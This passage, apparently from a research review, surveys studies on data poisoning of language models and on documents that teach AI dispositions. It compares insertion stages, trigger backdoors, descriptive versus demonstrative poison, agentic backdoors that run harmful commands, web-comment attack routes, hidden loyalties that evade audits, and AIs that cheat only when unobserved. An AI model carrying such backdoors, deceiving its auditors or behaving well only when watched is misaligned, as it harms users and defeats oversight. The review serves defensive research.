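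| Sam and colleagues | Treated text from the start | From 20% or 60% of the way | No, an earlier start means more | 1.7B |
| Feng and colleagues | Skill data mixed into pretraining | Skill data alone, in post-training | Yes, in one experiment | 135M and 1B |

The most obvious problem is that models given documents earlier may also read more of them. In the comparison by Tice and colleagues, the models that saw documents throughout training read eleven times as much, which may be why they kept more of the effect. Sam and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness but point out that their safest models did not have the most treated text, so quantity cannot be the only factor. Starting early still helped in the matched comparisons.

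Repetition complicates the comparison between early and late insertion because text spread through a long run is in effect refreshed. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied text that models in the open Pythia family had memorised. They found that updates from other text conflict with sequences that occur many times in the training data and cause forgetting, so the model needs many copies to retain them. Inserting text throughout training may therefore work well because the last copy comes near the end, which is also the argument for inserting text late. However, seeing every reflection twice did not help the 3-billion-parameter model much. The version with early and late reflections matched the early one on values and the late one on jailbreaks.

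Moving synthetic documents to a different training stage usually also changes the data they are mixed with. In midtraining or pretraining, they are a small part of each batch, and the surrounding text stops the model from drifting towards them alone. Documents made up half of the last stage in Tice and colleagues' design, and the late reflections were the only part of their documents that counted towards the loss. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting, though some remains because a model's capacity is limited. Feng and colleagues found that replay during post-training added to the benefit of early exposure and did not replace it.

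Learning rates differ so much between studies that "late" hardly means the same thing in each. OLMo 2 trained on late documents when the learning rate was low. Tice and colleagues restarted the learning rate for each stage, so they trained on their last documents at up to 19 times the final pretraining rate. This may be why so few updates moved the base models so far. Minder and colleagues trained on the early reflections mostly at the full rate and on the late ones while the rate was falling to zero, which could have put the late version at a disadvantage. But the late version resisted jailbreaks just as well, so its steps were not too small to teach the model anything. The late version also ran for nearly three times as many steps as the stage it replaced.

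Model scale may matter most, but the evidence on it is the thinnest. Minder and colleagues trained models of two sizes, with one run at each size. On the dilemmas, the early version's lead over the late one grew from about 4 points in the smaller model to 19 in the larger. On the harder constitution questions it grew from about 7 points to 14, and on jailbreaks it did not change. The larger model also had five times as many training tokens and about five times as many annotated documents, so its size alone may not explain the larger leads.

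The advantage of an early start does not seem to grow simply with model size. At 6.9 billion parameters, Tice and colleagues' model trained on well-behaved documents throughout beat the model given them only in the last stage by just 2 points on the article questions and 4 on the textbook questions, again with the "AI assistant" prompt. One possible explanation is that the documents described situations very like those in the test, which left less for an early start to add. The slightly larger lead on the unfamiliar textbook questions fits that explanation, but a lead that small could have come from differences between the two pretraining runs.

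## Where poisoned documents last longest

Developers can choose when to add documents. An attacker usually can't, and has to publish text and hope that it reaches a training corpus. It would be bad news for defenders if pretraining, the stage most open to outsiders, were also the stage where poison lasts longest. The argument that it is rests on four claims:

1. Pretraining data come largely from the open web, so an outsider can get text into them.
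2. A model can learn a disposition from text that only describes it.
3. Post-training corrects the behaviours its data cover, and nobody writes data against a disposition they don't know about.
4. What a model learns early is harder to remove than what it learns late.

The evidence for this argument is fairly good for narrow rules tied to a particular cue, but much weaker for a general bad disposition, such as a tendency to deceive, that would show up in ordinary use.

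### Can an outsider get text in?

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that an attacker could control up to 0.27 per cent of the training data for OLMo, an early open model, through Wikipedia alone. The estimate assumes that 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia is open to manipulation and that Wikipedia makes up 4.3 per cent of the data. Wikipedia's share of newer corpora is much smaller. It accounts for 0.067 per cent of documents in the corpus used for Olmo 3, so the same reasoning gives about 0.004 per cent.

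Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a broader route, public comments on other people's web pages. They left live sites alone. They took pages from a recent web crawl, swapped planted comments for the real ones in their own copies, and ran the results through the filters for Olmo 3's data. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is

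$$P(\text{takes comments}) \times P(\text{survives text extraction}) \times P(\text{passes filters}) = 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.13\%$$

That is about twice Wikipedia's share of documents, but it is a share of pages, not of text. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. To deliver 500 million tokens, the smaller dose Tice and colleagues used, an attacker would need 10 million surviving comments and more than 7 billion attempts. Comments could plausibly deliver a simple backdoor, which needs far less text, but not a disposition at the doses researchers have tested.

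Longer documents would need fewer attempts. *AI Integrity*, a policy report by Banerjee and Aarne (2026), describes a security researcher who placed text in public code repositories. DeepSeek R1 later trained on that text, which let users get past the model's safety rules. So outsiders can get text into training data, though how much they can get in varies greatly with the route.

### Poison that demonstrates and poison that describes

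Most poisoning experiments plant a trigger backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen phrase or cue. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned, and then applied SFT and DPO. Three of their four attacks used a trigger meant to make the model write gibberish, repeat its prompt (and any secrets in it), or comply with harmful requests. The fourth, belief manipulation, had no trigger. It made the model favour one product over a rival, or a false claim over the true one, for every user who asked.

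All the attacks except the one for harmful requests still had an effect after post-training. When the trigger was present, some models answered in gibberish up to 100 per cent of the time. The gibberish attack also worked when only 0.001 per cent of the tokens were poisoned.

Belief manipulation is the attack most like a disposition learned from documents because it changes behaviour everywhere. But the poisoned documents were conversations in which an assistant gave the biased answer, so they demonstrated the behaviour rather than describing it. Zhang and colleagues also counted an attack as persistent if it had any measurable effect after post-training, and they didn't measure most of the attacks beforehand. Their result therefore doesn't show how much of the original effect survived.

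Graf and colleagues measured this for three of the same brand comparisons in smaller models, with 0.1 per cent of tokens poisoned. The table shows how many percentage points more often the poisoned model preferred the planted brand than a clean model did, before and after SFT.

| Parameters | Poison written as chat transcripts | Retention | Poison written as plain text | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
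| 65M | 18.6 → 7.4 | 40% | 17.7 → 9.0 | 51% |
| 260M | 19.6 → 4.9 | 25% | 19.6 → 2.0 | 10% |
| 709M | 20.7 → 0.9 | 4% | 17.4 → 0.1 | 1% |
| 1.3B | 19.0 → 2.6 | 14% | 18.2 → −0.3 | None |

In the larger models, almost none of the bias remained after a single stage of clean training. The measured drop may overstate the forgetting, because the team tested each base model in the format of its own poison and every finished model in a chat format. Still, this is the best available measurement of an untriggered bias planted in pretraining, and it is evidence against the claim that such poison lasts.

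The strongest evidence on the other side appeared in October 2026, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* by Hu, Hu and colleagues (not the team that wrote the reward-hacking documents). Hu's team pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poison meant to make the model run a harmful command whenever a cue appeared. The team then trained the models to work as agents that run commands on a computer, using clean SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. One version of the poison demonstrated the behaviour in sample conversations, and the other stated the rule in ordinary prose, an approach taken from work on synthetic document finetuning.

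Describing the behaviour worked far better than demonstrating it. When the cue was something that occurs naturally in a user's request, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of prompts with descriptions, and on 3.2 per cent with demonstrations. When the cue was a rare string that an attacker would have to plant in front of the agent, the figures were 10.5 per cent and zero. Post-training did little to remove the backdoor once the model had learned to act as an agent. With the natural cue, the rate was 92.0 per cent after SFT, 91.3 after DPO and 92.7 after reinforcement learning.

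These rates look higher than they would for a single attempt. If each try succeeds with probability p, then

$$P(\text{at least one success in 32}) = 1 - (1-p)^{32}$$

so 92.7 per cent corresponds to p of about 8 per cent, and 10.5 per cent to about 0.35 per cent. (If some prompts are more susceptible than others, the average p is somewhat higher.) An attacker with many chances may not mind, but these are not agents that misbehave every time.

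Hu, Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a pattern of response, which later conversations overwrite, while descriptions teach a fact that the model can use in new settings. The demonstrations also imitated various chat formats but deliberately left out the one the finished agent used, so the model may have tied the behaviour to the wrong format. Either way, the result supports the claim that behaviour taught by description can outlast behaviour taught by demonstration, though only for one fixed command. The team leaves open whether behaviour that can't be reduced to a memorised string would last as well.

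### What post-training corrects

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the attack that failed was a backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests, which the safety data taught them to refuse. Nothing in the data discouraged the behaviours that other attacks taught, such as producing gibberish or preferring one brand of printer. This fits the idea that post-training corrects what its data cover, though the team offers another explanation, that the models were too weak to learn something as complicated as the failed backdoor. With the trigger present, they often produced incoherent text instead of harmful answers.

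In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to remove a backdoor that made models switch from English to German after a trigger. As a stand-in for safety training, they fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. In Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters that they had poisoned during pretraining, 2,000 such examples brought the backdoor's success rate almost to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they had poisoned through fine-tuning, it took at least 100 examples to bring the rate below 30 per cent.

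The corrective examples never included the trigger, so a developer can weaken a backdoor without finding its trigger, but does need a rough idea of the behaviour it produces. The researchers in this experiment knew the behaviour because they had chosen it. A developer who suspects nothing would have to hope that general training against deception, sabotage or unsafe commands covers the backdoor's behaviour.

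In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor during SFT instead. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2 per cent) made models comply with more than 90 per cent of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Clean DPO, or clean reinforcement learning against a preference model, then reduced the compliance rate almost to zero.

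The team describes the backdoor as deactivated, because poison in a later stage could bring it back. The evidence for this is strongest in reinforcement learning. Poisoning 5 per cent of the preference data had almost no effect on a model with clean SFT, but it succeeded in the larger models whose SFT had also been poisoned. The earlier poison mattered less in DPO, where poisoning 1.5 per cent of the preference pairs achieved 92.8 per cent success without it. When the team put a clean DPO stage between poisoned SFT and poisoned reinforcement learning, the backdoor largely failed to return.

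All of this poison consisted of example responses. The later poison contained more examples of the same behaviour, so in the terms used earlier, the result is an effect on later learning, not reversion. It doesn't show whether harmless fine-tuning by a customer would reactivate the backdoor.

### Why a trigger helps a behaviour last

Reinforcement learning, as noted earlier, can penalise only what a model does during training. The expected number of times a bad behaviour turns up is

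$$E = N \times q \times p$$

where N is the number of attempts, q the share of prompts that contain the cue, and p the rate of the behaviour when the cue is there. Suppose there are a million attempts. A general habit that needs no cue (q = 1) and appears 2 per cent of the time turns up 20,000 times. A backdoor with p of 8 per cent and a cue in one prompt in 10,000 turns up 8 times. If the cue is a string that nobody types by accident, it never turns up at all.

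Supervised training has a similar limitation. Clean examples train the model to behave normally in the contexts they contain, and affect its behaviour in other contexts only indirectly. A behaviour tied to a trigger that never appears in those examples is therefore less exposed to the training than a preference that needs no trigger. For example, every clean document or even-handed answer about cars can affect a preference for Citroën over Renault.

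This may help to explain why the evidence on model size conflicts. Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of an untriggered preference. Hu, Hu and colleagues found the reverse for a rule with a natural cue, where success after all post-training rose from 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9 at 1.7 billion and 92.7 at 4 billion. Perhaps larger models are better at keeping a rule for special circumstances separate from their everyday behaviour, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

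A trigger doesn't fully protect a disposition from later training, as the test with German questions showed. Some dispositions learned from documents also have triggers. A document can describe an AI that cheats only when nobody is checking, or only in a certain kind of work, and a model that learns this might behave well throughout post-training. Some of the experiments described earlier found models whose misbehaviour depended on context in this way. A broad disposition with a natural condition attached could influence behaviour as widely as a belief while being protected from later training by its trigger, and this case most deserves testing.

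### Is early poison harder to remove?

In the experiments on timing, the effects of documents about well-behaved AIs lasted somewhat better when the documents appeared throughout pretraining. Documents about misbehaving AIs left a small lasting increase in misbehavior, but only when they appeared late. So there is some evidence that good dispositions last longer when models learn them early, but none so far that bad ones do.

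Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia from points about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway and almost at the end, each time adding text poisoned with a backdoor trigger at the same learning rate. The backdoor took hold after about four poisoned batches in every case. When they continued from the latest point on clean text, its success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. The rate would therefore drop about as much between 10 and 100 clean steps as between 100 and 1,000, so the backdoor weakens quickly at first and then more slowly.

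With such a curve, some of the backdoor would remain after a very long run, but the clean training covered only about the last thousand of 143,000 steps. In another experiment in the same paper, three ways of mixing the poison into the data produced backdoors that were equally strong at first but faded at different speeds. The team chose not to draw a general rule from these three cases.

Poisoned web documents also appear throughout training, not just early on. Zhang and colleagues, Hu, Hu and colleagues, and Souly and colleagues (in their main experiment) all scattered them at random through the corpus, as would happen in practice. The poison may last partly because some copies come near the end of the run, so an attacker who could only place text in the first tenth might achieve much less.

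### How much text it takes

Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each on an amount of data suited to its size, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. About 250 poisoned documents, or 420,000 tokens, were enough to make every model produce gibberish after a trigger, but 100 were not. The success of this simple backdoor depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the corpus.

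Dispositions are a different matter. The table compares doses, with the result after whatever post-training each team applied.

| What the text was meant to teach | Poisoned tokens | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger (Souly and colleagues) | 0.42M | Not tested |
| Harmful command after a rare string, described (Hu, Hu and colleagues) | 0.5M | 1.4% of prompts in 32 tries |
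| The same, larger dose | 100M | 10.5% of prompts in 32 tries |
| Preference for a brand, 1.3B model (Graf and colleagues) | About 52M | Little or nothing |
| Reward hacking (Hu, Wright and colleagues) | 150M, read three times | Weak traces |
| Bad choices by AIs (OpenAI) | 340M | Little difference outside questions like the documents |
| Bad choices by AIs, late (Tice and colleagues) | 500M | About 6 points above the control |
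| Bad choices by AIs, throughout (Tice and colleagues) | 5.5B | Below the control |

The teams that tried to teach a bad disposition used hundreds to thousands of times as much text as a simple backdoor needs, and got weak or mixed results. This seems to be partly because a disposition is more complex. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned models to favour one politician under certain conditions. The models learned this loyalty slowly, whereas a backdoor with a fixed trigger reached about 100 per cent success within 1,000 samples in the same set-up.

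Dispositions may not need such large doses. Kutasov and colleagues changed agentic behaviour with 14 million tokens of stories about good conduct. Nobody appears to have varied the dose of bad documents and followed each model through post-training. If the number of documents matters for dispositions too, 500 million tokens would be under 0.01 per cent of a corpus like Olmo 3's. That share is easy to overlook, but it is a lot of text for an outsider to place.

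### Comparing the insertion points

| | Pretraining | Midtraining | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can add text | Anyone who publishes on the web, if the filters let it through | Mostly insiders; an outsider only if the developer selects their text | Insiders, contractors and suppliers of datasets |
| Dose with a known effect | 0.42M tokens for a simple trigger, 100M for a described rule | 500M tokens of stories about bad AIs | 90 examples for a trigger |
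| What survived later training | A described rule with a natural cue almost entirely; a brand preference hardly at all | About a quarter of the effect of the stories | Almost nothing after clean DPO or reinforcement learning |

Poison in the post-training column looks fragile only because more training followed it. Poison added in the last stage only has to survive what customers do to the model. Sanderson and colleagues also found that a backdoor planted in DPO carried over into reinforcement learning better than one planted in SFT.

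Midtraining could be the worst stage for a model to pick up a bad disposition. Text seen at this stage changes a model a lot, and developers often draw part of the mixture from the best of the pretraining corpus, so a well-written planted article might be selected and seen again during midtraining. Hu, Hu and colleagues name midtraining as an untested case, and no experiment has compared the same descriptive poison, at the same dose, at all three training stages.

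Comparisons between studies don't show that poison lasts longer when it is planted in pretraining. The backdoor for harmful requests disappeared after safety training that opposed it, both when Zhang and colleagues planted it in pretraining and when Sanderson and colleagues planted it in SFT. However, Souly and colleagues note that in an earlier Anthropic experiment, backdoors fine-tuned into Claude models survived safety training, especially in larger models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad.

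Pretraining is therefore the stage most exposed to poisoning, and narrow rules learned then last if post-training never addresses them. The evidence doesn't show that a general disposition to misbehave lasts longer when learned in pretraining than in later stages, and the only poison that clearly lasted had a trigger.

### Failures that tests may miss

Planting dispositions in pretraining might be risky even when the intentions are good. *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, an undated post marked as speculative, argues that a capable model might recognise documents portraying well-behaved AIs as fabricated. The model could then take on a persona familiar from fiction, the character who discovers that their upbringing was a lie and distrusts their makers. According to the post, a persona adopted in pretraining would probably survive post-training, for the same reason that developers hope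 good dispositions will, and the model would fail in ways that are hard to notice.

Commenters reasonably objected that there is no experimental evidence for the effect and that a model might equally resent ordinary post-training. Slocum and colleagues found that attributing documents to more or less reliable sources hardly changed what models believed. One commenter added that a model would have to understand its situation during pretraining, or later recall the documents in detail, and would have little reason to single them out from all the other synthetic text it had seen. Developers could also tell the model what the documents are for.

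The author replied that Slocum and colleagues used about 20 million tokens, against 11 billion in alignment pretraining. Each of Tice and colleagues' main models saw about half of the 11 billion. This difference in scale shows only that the question is open. The resentful persona seems to me an unlikely default outcome, and telling the model the truth about the documents takes almost no effort. The more general point, that dispositions often survive post-training because nobody noticed them, is sound.

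A disposition can be hard to detect even when it isn't deeply planted. Lamerton and Roger used SFT on example conversations to make a model loyal to a particular politician, and about 70 per cent of suitable conversations activated the loyalty. Auditors who could only talk to the model, and didn't know which politician it favoured, detected the loyalty in none of their scripted tests. When they knew the name, their best method succeeded 17 per cent of the time. The team did no further training afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show whether the loyalty would survive it.

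A literature search found no study that uses documents describing a hidden objective to plant it at several stages of training, then follows it through a full modern pipeline. Lamerton and Roger study a hidden objective, but without descriptive documents or later training. Hu, Hu and colleagues use documents and a full pipeline, but plant only a fixed command.

### What defenders can do

Screening training data for format won't catch descriptive poison, which looks like any other article or technical note. Developers can instead screen by subject, looking closely at documents that say what an AI does, or should do, in particular circumstances. The large dose makes this easier, because hundreds of millions of tokens on one theme form a visible cluster, whereas 250 documents could be hidden almost anywhere. A filter that catches 90 per cent of planted documents forces the attacker to plant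 ten times as many to get the same number through, and one that catches 99 per cent, a hundred times as many.

Graf and colleagues propose treating user comments separately from the rest of a page, giving less weight to sites where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different crawls. Banerjee and Aarne want auditable records of where training data came from, which would also help a developer trace a bad behaviour to its source. In Graf and colleagues' test, having a language model rewrite web text before training removed gibberish, but about two-thirds of planted claims survived.

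Developers should test for bad dispositions after post-training, whatever the base model showed. Hu, Hu and colleagues saw little sign of their backdoor until supervised fine-tuning had taught the models the agent's format, and ordinary capability tests never revealed it. Developers should test again after further training, including harmless fine-tuning by customers, because behaviour that post-training only suppressed can return.

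How many times testers try a prompt matters as much as when they test. If a model misbehaves on 0.35 per cent of tries, a tester needs about 850 tries on the right prompt for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once. Prompts should cover the situations that the suspicious documents describe, because a general questionnaire may never include the cue that triggers the misbehaviour.

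A developer who suspects a behaviour can remedy it with a small amount of contradicting data, as both the German questions and the 164 voyage assignments showed. Checking an agent's actions before they run would also catch a harmful command, whatever caused it. Hu, Hu and colleagues consider this more practical than guaranteeing clean data.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their large pretraining runs, at several doses, and check which ones remain at the end. Developers could do the same with descriptions of a harmless habit. That would measure survival in a full production pipeline, which academic teams can't afford to reproduce.
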